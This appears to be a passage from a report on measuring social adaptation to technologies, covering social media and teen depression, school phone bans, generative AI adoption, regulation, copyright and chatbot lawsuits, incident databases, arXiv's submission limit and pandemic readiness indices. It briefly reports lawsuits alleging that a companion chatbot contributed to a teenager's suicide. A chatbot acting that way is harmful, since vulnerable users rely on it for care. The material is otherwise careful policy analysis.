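The American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015 smartphones and social media replaced play and time with friends, and that children lost sleep and attention as a result. As evidence, he cites the rise in depression and self-harm at about the same time in several English-speaking and Nordic countries, especially among girls. He also cites the natural experiments and the higher rates of depression among girls who use social media heavily. He recommends no social media before 16 and no phones in schools.

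Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* and argued that science does not support its central claim that social media is causing an epidemic of teenage mental illness. Many studies that follow the same teenagers over time find no effect of social media on later depression. Heffer and colleagues (2019) found instead that girls who were already depressed went on to use social media more. Odgers suggests looking at other causes, such as poverty, violence and the effects of the 2008 recession on families. Haidt replies that American unemployment fell through the 2010s while teenage depression rose, and that a recession would not have hit girls harder in so many countries.

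The two sides also interpret the same correlations differently. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and colleagues answer that this average mixes boys with girls and television with Instagram. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation between 0.15 and 0.20, or 2% to 4% of the variation. A correlation of that size could matter a great deal if social media lowers well-being across tens of millions of people, but it would not be evidence of harm if it arises only because depressed girls go online more.

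Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. Later that year a committee of the National Academies of Sciences found that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, which is compatible with the warning. Haidt argues that companies should have to show that a product for children is safe, as drug makers do. Odgers fears that blaming phones will draw money and attention away from children who need treatment.

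On balance, the best-designed studies point to a real but small average harm among young adults, perhaps larger for young women. These findings can't account for most of the rise in teenage depression, and hardly any of the studies tested children aged 11 to 15, the group Haidt is most concerned about.

### Changing norms and phones in schools

Public opinion about social media has changed faster than the scientific evidence. In Pew's surveys, the share of teenagers who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in 2024, although only 14% in 2024 thought it had harmed them personally. Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that during jury selection in Oakland, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children.

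School phone bans are the clearest change in behavior. Florida passed the first statewide restriction in 2023, and by the end of 2025 more than thirty states had a law or policy. Pew found that support for banning phones in class rose from 68% of adults in 2024 to 74% in 2025, well outside the margin of error. The bans cover games and messages as well as social media, and most schools adopted them to improve attention in lessons.

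Evaluations of school phone bans have found modest and mixed effects. *Ill Communication* (Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy, 2016) compared English schools that banned phones in different years and found that test scores rose by about 6% of a standard deviation, with the gains going to the weakest pupils. A similar study in Sweden found no effect. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found less bullying and fewer girls seeing specialists for psychological problems. In a large Florida district, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose sharply at first as schools enforced the ban, and that test scores improved slightly in the second year.

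Goodyear and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring exposure. They compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found that those at schools with strict rules used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day. But their total use over the week was no lower and their well-being was no better. Nobody assigned the rules at random, so the schools may have differed in other ways. Still, the pupils seem to have made up the time at home. Better lessons would be reason enough for many schools to keep a ban, but a ban probably won't do much for depression.

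### What the five measures show

The adoption curve is the clearest of the five measures for social media, rising from 5% of adults in 2005 to 72% in 2021, but it misses how much more intensively teenagers now use the platforms and how what they see has changed. Regulatory lag was two years for children's privacy and more than twenty for compulsive use, by which time nearly every American teenager was a user. The courts are still working out their response. Two verdicts are under appeal, similar claims have brought widely differing amounts, and a coming drop in filings may reflect signed releases more than safer products. There is no harm rate, and the best substitutes are a data series on depression, which has fallen since 2021 for unknown reasons, and experiments that find small average effects in adults. Norms have changed the most, and quickly, as parents, jurors and teenagers have turned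 against heavy use by children. Americans have begun to adapt to social media, but they can't yet tell whether the changes are reducing the harm.

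## Generative AI up to late 2026

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing work. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. In September 2026, less than four years later, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users. Records for cars, cards and social media go back at least twenty years, but the oldest useful data series for generative AI go back about three, and the product changes every few months.

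### Many users, few hours

A weekly user may be a student who asks one question or a programmer who works with the software all day. The Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, also asks about hours. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports from the survey that in August 2026, 60.8% of respondents used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, but it took up only 5.3% of all working hours. Averaged over only the workers who use it, that is about 13% of their working time, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Respondents' answers imply that it saved 2.1% of all working hours, or about two hours a week per user.

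The same survey gave higher figures in May, at 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Summer holidays or an unusual sample could explain the fall, and one wave is not enough to show a lasting decline. But time saved has also stopped growing. It rose from 1.6% of hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026 (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*), and was slightly lower in August.

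A small group of heavy users raises the average. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. More than half of workers used AI less than once a month or not at all. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of the hours saved. These are people's own estimates, which may be no more accurate than their estimates of time spent online.

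Estimates of business adoption vary even more. The US Census Bureau runs a survey every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees. Ramp, a corporate card issuer, counts the customers that paid for an AI product, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives its latest figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) compares several such surveys, and TechInformed reports the note's highest figure.

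| Who counts as an adopter | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employees, winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries whose executives say they use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
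| US workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% | TechInformed |

The first two rows differ because large firms adopt AI more often. The Ramp figure probably overstates adoption among American businesses, because Ramp's customers are not a random sample. It also misses free tools and AI built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. None of the rows measures how deeply firms use AI. In the executives' survey, respondents themselves used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

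Changing a survey question can move measured adoption as much as a real change in use. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The next wording change had hardly any effect. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that after a presidential order the Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October 2026. The share went from 24.6% to 24.2%, then to 25.0% two weeks later.

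Even the data collected with consistent wording cannot show where adoption will level off. Adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. S-shaped curves that level off at 40% and at 80% can both pass through those two points, but the first would reach 36% by October 2028 and the second 45%. Firms' plans have been a better guide over short periods. In the winter 2025–26 survey, they implied adoption of 22% within six months, and the figure in mid-July was 21.5%.

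### Rules drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which can both write poems and screen job applicants. The EU's governments and Parliament added rules for these models during negotiations, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

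Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fining makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the act's strict rules for high-risk uses.

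In the United States, the states acted first. Since May 2024, Utah has required businesses to tell customers who ask that they are dealing with AI. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in high-stakes decisions the same month but later postponed it. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The other requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's law on large models in December 2025. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

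| First rule or enforcement | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator blocks ChatGPT for about a month | March 2023 | 4 |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | August 2023 | 8 |
| Utah's disclosure law | May 2024 | 17 |
| EU bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 26 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 |
| California's two laws | January 2026 | 37 |
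| EU powers to enforce duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 |

Measured in years, regulation of generative AI has come quickly. The first federal vehicle standards came more than sixty years after Connecticut's speed limit, and strict limits on card fees took half a century. The response looks slower when measured by how many people already used the technology when regulation began. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about a third of Europeans aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, the year that legal duties covering the underlying models began. That is twice the share of American families with a bank card when Congress first regulated credit cards.

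### What courts have decided

In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, counted 142 American copyright cases against AI companies in September 2026. The main issue in most of them is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025, two judges in the same California court ruled within two days of each other on whether training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use. In a case against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but said he did so because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought large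 numbers of machine-written books could harm the market for human-written ones.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each. The law allowed damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a trial could have cost between about $360 million and $72 billion. As with Meta's settlement with the states, the worst outcome probably mattered more than the most likely one. The settlement gives other authors a price for pirated copies, but it did not produce an appeal ruling on training. That question was still open in September 2026, when the US government filed a statement supporting the companies in one of the cases, as Butterick reports.

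Courts in Britain and Germany disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so infringed copyright. In the United States it is fairly settled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, as a federal appeals court held in March 2025.

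Lawsuits over harm from chatbots are at an earlier stage. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son took his own life. He had spent months talking to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product that could be defective, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company denied responsibility.

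The Garcia case settled before an appeals court could decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. The settlement also left open whether Section 230, which shields companies from liability for what their users post, covers text written by a company's own software. Settlements between companies and families can therefore reduce the number of lawsuits without making the law clearer.

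### Counting incidents

Two public collections track harm from AI in different ways. Volunteers and researchers built the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other report of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system may have played a part. Editors check submissions and group reports of the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. Software scans news worldwide, picks out articles about AI, groups those describing the same event and labels each event by type of harm. The OECD separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have.

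The human editors can judge a doubtful case but can't read everything. The software reads far more, but may mislabel events, and it sees only what journalists write about. Neither collection knows how much people use AI. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56% on the year before. The number of reports is the product of three things:

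reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

In the invented example below, reports rise by 60% in each version of the second year.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 billion | 1 | 5% | 50 |
| Second year: safer use, more reporting | 2 billion | 0.4 | 10% | 80 |
| Second year: more use | 2 billion | 0.8 | 5% | 80 |
| Second year: more dangerous use | 1 billion | 1.6 | 5% | 80 |

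Total harm falls by a fifth in the first version of the second year and rises by 60% in the second and third. The harm rate falls in the first two versions and rises in the third. The reports alone do not show which version happened. Dividing incidents by ChatGPT's users would not help much, because many incidents involve other systems, such as self-driving cars, face recognition and faked videos. The reporting duties in the AI Act and California's law should eventually produce a more complete count of serious incidents, but the companies will still hold the usage figures.

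OpenAI has published one figure with a proper denominator. In October 2025 it estimated from its own records that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed, since many would have had such thoughts anyway. But it measures exposure to possible harm, as miles driven do for cars. If the company also reported how often its answers in those conversations were unsafe, and let outsiders check, the result would be a harm rate.

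Job loss is another harm that can be measured as a rate. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, according to Tabarrok, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. On this evidence AI had not yet caused widespread job losses, though the figures give every firm equal weight regardless of size, and firms may not mention people they decided not to hire.

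### Opinions and habits

Americans became worried about AI quickly and then stayed worried. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled, to 34%. Concern barely changed as use spread, and it did not stop more people from trying ChatGPT.

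Many people also use AI without trusting it. In a Census Bureau survey of households taken in June 2025 and released in April 2026, 35% of respondents said someone in their household had used AI to find information, and 14% trusted the information it gave (USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026)). Distrust may be useful if it makes people check the answers, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

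Workplaces have not settled on common practice. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. People in the same job therefore often differ over whether to use it at all. Some school districts have banned students from using AI outright.

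### arXiv's limit on submissions

The clearest measured case of an institution responding to generative AI comes from science. arXiv is a free website where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is genuine research. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its announcement of the new policy, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

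Moderators at arXiv had relied on a natural limit to how many papers one person could write, and stepped in only when someone far exceeded it. AI tools removed that limit. According to Gault (2026), arXiv reported more thin papers on narrow subjects, more authors splitting one study into several papers, and more dense AI-written text. A small proportion of authors took up much of the moderators' time, and other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

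From 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two papers per calendar month. The limit covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers submitted by a co-author (theHigherGeometer, 2026). The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the rule by having members take turns submitting.

In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026)), 4% more than in September. The limit may still have reduced submissions, because October is often a busy month. In 2024 submissions rose 18% from September to October, from 20,569 to about 24,200. The same increase in 2026 would have brought about 47,500 submissions, so the limit may have prevented some 5,400, or one in nine. This estimate relies on one earlier year and could easily be wrong by thousands.

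Total submissions are also the wrong measure of success, because arXiv wanted to protect moderators' time. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers, and that ratio works as a harm rate. If both it and the waiting time for ordinary authors fall, the limit is working even if submissions keep rising. arXiv should also watch for displacement, such as papers that authors hold back until the next month, submit under a colleague's name or post on another site.

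Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice with AI tools should be. But arXiv did not say what rejection rate, waiting time or new tool would let it lift the limit, so nobody will be able to tell when the limit has served its purpose.

### The moving target

The limit was arXiv's fourth response in about a year. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submitted careless AI-written work. An email address stopped being a good filter once software could write a plausible paper, which had previously taken skill and weeks of effort.

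Adaptation to generative AI is hard to measure because the technology is a moving target. People adapt to what it can do now, and what they have learned may not apply when the next version can do more. Bernardi and colleagues judge adaptation with capability held fixed, which is right in principle, but a given generative AI capability may be out of date before anyone has gathered the data. Car models also changed every year, but a driver who learned in 1930 that speed was dangerous was still right in 1960.

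Suppose a new generation of AI arrives each January and causes 10 harms per million uses at first, and that people learn to halve this rate within a year. If all their learning carries over to the next generation, the rate falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If none does, the rate returns to 10 every January and falls to 5 by every December. In that second case, a researcher who studied any one generation would find that society had adapted quickly, even though the average harm rate never improved from year to year. If each generation also began with a higher rate than the one before, the average would rise even though people kept adapting.

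Some forms of adaptation should last longer than others. OpenAI released a tool for recognising AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate, having correctly flagged only 26% of AI-written samples. A rule that authors answer for whatever appears under their name doesn't depend on detecting AI use, so better models don't weaken it in the same way. Laws that depend on a technical threshold are more fragile. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations measures the computing used in training, and if developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, dangerous models will fall below it. The Commission can update the threshold, but this helps only if it does so in time.

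### How fast can society change?

The moving target matters less if the technology's effects arrive slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They expect the models to keep improving quickly, but even if AI could suggest a new drug in an afternoon, for example, the clinical trials would still take years.

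The figures on working hours support Kapoor and colleagues. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, most American workers who use generative AI do so for a small part of the week, and few firms report any effect. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that institutions have time to reform. They think slowing change can be valuable, but consider it a mistake to protect existing arrangements for their own sake, as in the resistance to self-driving cars.

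Others think the comparison with older technologies is wrong. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and on making AI systems follow human intentions. Some heads of AI companies expect a century of progress within a few years. If AI takes over much of AI research, the models could improve faster than any institution can respond and remove some of the bottlenecks themselves. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests for this possibility, though their reviewers' verdict applies only to the agents they tested.

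The adoption figures are also a better guide to benefits than to harms. A hospital must retrain staff and change its procedures before AI helps its patients, while a swindler or an author with a stack of machine-written papers needs no one's approval. At arXiv, a small proportion of authors caused much of the trouble, and the people trying to cope with it had to make slow organisational changes. Similarly, one person with a capable model can search for flaws in software that millions of people run. Where a few users can do the damage, slow adoption by everyone else gives little protection and may delay the defences. The argument of Kapoor and colleagues is therefore strongest for jobs and productivity, and weakest for deliberate misuse. They partly allow for this by calling society's resilience the most neglected defence.

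### The five measures in late 2026

Generative AI has spread faster than cars, payment cards or social media did, but it takes up about 5% of American working hours, and adoption data do not yet show where its use will level off. The regulatory lag was four months if measured to Italy's action under older privacy law, and 44 months if measured to the date the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Copyright suits are still multiplying, courts have not settled whether training is fair use, and the main chatbot cases have ended in settlements that set no precedent. There is no overall harm rate, because incident databases count news reports and only the companies know how much people use their systems. Public concern rose sharply by 2023 and has stayed high, while people in the same job still differ widely in how they use AI at work. Institutions are responding faster than they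 did to earlier technologies, but so far there is much better evidence of what they have done than of how it has affected harm.

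## Scores of national readiness, and how one fared in the COVID-19 pandemic

The harms that governments fear most from AI, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, have not happened, so nobody can calculate a rate for them. Researchers have therefore tried to measure readiness, meaning a country's resources and plans for dealing with such harms. A government can act on a readiness score before the harm occurs, but the score is useful only if countries that do well on it later suffer less. Nobody can check that yet for AI, but the COVID-19 pandemic tested a similar score for epidemics.

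### Scoring a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to assess how well a country would withstand attacks that people carried out with the help of advanced AI. The method starts from a particular risk and sorts the factors that affect it into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to hurt. Coping capacity covers whatever helps it respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the following years by making an attack less likely or less damaging. Assessors then choose measurable indicators to stand in for each category and fill them in from statistics, questionnaires or expert opinion.

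| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of firms that have suffered an incident | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals; how widely organisations install security patches | Stockpiles of medicines; training for emergency crews and hospital staff |
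| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term plans for health emergencies |

The categories overlap. For example, hospital beds count towards vulnerability here, but they also help a country cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated it from adaptive capacity, but decided this would be too hard to measure. Their measure of adaptive capacity also differs from adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it, because a country gets credit for requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders whether or not the rule has ever stopped anyone.

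Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, whose AI policy they knew well. Some figures had an obvious comparison, such as the 30.5% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees that had been hit by cyberattacks, against an OECD average of 19.5%. Others were hard to interpret. Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stood in for its supply of security professionals, but nobody knows how many a country needs. One entry is a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies, judged against NATO's standard.

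Many of the sources were international rankings, which compare countries with each other rather than with a standard of adequate readiness. Australia ranked second for oversight of dangerous biological research with a score of only 50%, and it did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It was in the top tier of a United Nations cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. It ranked fifth for healthcare capacity with 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, although the OECD average was 4.6.

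Gandhi and colleagues did not try to give Australia a total score. They had not defined an adequate level of resilience and had no comparable results for other countries, so a total of 68, say, would have meant nothing. They would also have had to choose weights, for example by deciding how many hospital beds make up for a missing rule on DNA orders. They concluded only that Australia could probably improve its medical stockpiles, its screening and training for chemical and biological attacks, its government's cybersecurity and its cyber workforce. Someone who had read the underlying audits could have reached most of these conclusions without the framework, which mainly collects them in one place.

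### Scoring a company

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks for people. It uses 16 indicators to assess how much a company adds to society's resilience or takes away from it. A company adds to vulnerability by spreading its agents widely and letting them act without approval. It adds to coping capacity by giving customers a way to halt an agent or undo its mistakes, and to adaptive capacity by testing agents before release and reporting incidents publicly.

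As an illustration, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant passages by indicator. Coverage was strongest where safety measures also help sales, as with tools that verify an agent's identity. It was weakest on commitments that could cost the company money, such as firm limits on what it will release or compensation for people its agents harm. The number of passages was a poor measure of commitment, since risk thresholds had the most of any indicator, 25, although Simons and colleagues list firm limits among the weak areas.

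The method measures only what a company discloses. Microsoft may do things it hasn't published, and Simons and colleagues could not verify that it does what it has published. There is no evidence yet that a good profile is associated with less harm. They suggest that a later study use incident databases to check whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or less severe incidents.

### An index of pandemic preparedness

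The Global Health Security Index, one of the sources for the Australian trial, has faced such a test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the research arm of *The Economist*. The first edition appeared in October 2019, about two months before China reported the first COVID-19 cases. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 using 140 questions. These covered disease prevention, detection and response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure. The average score was 40.2, and the United States came first with 83.5.

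*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) tested whether countries with higher scores found their first case sooner and had fewer deaths. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported cases. The 13 that the index rated "most prepared" took a median of 26 days from the end of December to find their first case, the 11 in the middle group took 30 days, and the two "least prepared" took 27. The expected number of infected travellers from China predicted detection time much better. These medians leave out countries that had cases but failed to notice them, which a good detection score ought to identify.

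The index did worse on deaths. Up to 1 July 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more reported deaths per million people (a correlation of 0.31). In a model with several factors, each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate, while the index score made no detectable difference. The World Health Organization's own assessment of preparedness, the Joint External Evaluation, did no better. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.82), which shows that agreement between readiness scores is weak evidence that either is useful.

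### Age, missing deaths and timing

Reported deaths per person are a poor way to compare countries. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries, which score well on the index, have older populations. Rich countries also test more people and record causes of death more reliably, so the index partly predicted how completely a country would count its COVID-19 deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined first-wave deaths missing from official COVID-19 figures and found that the index's detection score stood out among its scores as a predictor of them.

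Timing matters too, because the virus reached well-connected countries first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the United Kingdom and the larger European Union countries, and found that the correlation between score and death rate reversed during the pandemic. These countries keep fairly good records, so under-reporting is a less likely explanation. But vaccines were available by mid-2021, and the countries with higher scores may have been richer or quicker to vaccinate.

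The most thorough reanalysis is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*. It covers 183 countries and replaces reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 minus the number that would normally have occurred. It then corrects for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by an expected number:

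comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Suppose the American rate is 50 per 100,000 for people under 65 and 1,500 per 100,000 for everyone else, and two countries of 10 million people each have 20,000 excess deaths. If 20% of the first country's people are 65 or over, its expected deaths are 34,000 and its ratio is 0.6. If only 4% of the second country's people are that old, its expected deaths are 10,800 and its ratio is 1.9. The second country's ratio is about three times as high, even though the two countries have the same crude death rate.

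The table gives the correlation between the index and deaths in each study. A negative correlation means that countries rated as better prepared tended to have fewer deaths, as the makers of the index would hope.

| Study | Countries | Measure of deaths | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Reported, to July 2020 | +0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Larger EU countries and UK | Death rate, early in the pandemic | +0.52 |
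| Goldschmidt | Same | Death rate, to the end of 2020 | None |
| Goldschmidt | Same | Death rate, to July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess, not corrected for age | +0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess, corrected for age | −0.39 |

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* made the same corrections one at a time and found a similar pattern 300 days after each country's first case. A score ten points higher on the index was associated with a death rate 3% higher in the reported figures, 7% lower after correcting for missing deaths, and 10% lower after also correcting for age. Only the last result was close to statistical significance.

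### How much the reanalysis settles

When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. The result hardly changed when they used the 2019 edition of the index instead of the 2021 one, so it does not depend on improvements that countries made during the pandemic. But the link between the score and mortality disappeared when the excess-death estimates came from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre.

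The three sets of estimates differ most for low-scoring countries, which matter most to the comparison. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Ledesma and colleagues point out that the other two sets follow reported deaths more closely, and that post-mortem studies in Africa suggest that reports missed about nine deaths in ten. But *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, the source of IHME's figures, had national records of all deaths for only 74 of 191 countries and territories, and used a statistical model where records were missing. One of the model's predictors is a measure of healthcare quality, so a country with poor healthcare and no records tends to get a high estimated death toll. Such a country also tends to score badly on the index, so the model itself may have produced some of the correlation.

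The parts of the index that tracked deaths best had little to do with pandemics. The correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59 for the risk environment and −0.60 for government effectiveness, one item within it. It was −0.25 for detection, −0.12 for practising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they lowered their threshold for statistical significance to 0.0009 to avoid chance findings. After allowing for income, the overall score narrowly missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.0015, and the risk environment was the only one of the six categories to meet it. The published confidence interval for the overall score should include the same correction but excludes zero, so the two results do not quite agree. The risk environment was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of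 estimates.

Three of the paper's eight authors worked for NTI, which announced the result under the headline *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality Rates*. A correlation of −0.39 means the score accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States ranked first on the index but had the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. The paper describes the index as an inventory of resources and plans, "not intended to serve as a predictive model", but also concludes that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths.

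The early studies could not show that preparedness was useless, because they used a measure of harm that better-prepared countries were bound to record more fully. It will remain unclear whether the index predicts deaths until more countries count them. If it does, the reason may be that competent governments both score well and handle emergencies well. In that case, a country could raise its score by writing plans without saving any lives. That possibility weakens the case for using the index's scores to assess readiness for AI-assisted biological attacks, as the Australian trial did.

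### Heat deaths, with the hazard held fixed

Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, took the opposite approach to a similar question. Instead of scoring American states on how well they had prepared for heat, they measured how many people a hot day killed, and how that number changed over the twentieth century. They combined monthly death counts for each state from 1900 to 2004 with daily temperatures from weather stations, and estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

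log(monthly death rate) = θ × (days averaging above 90°F) + terms for other temperatures, state, season, year and income

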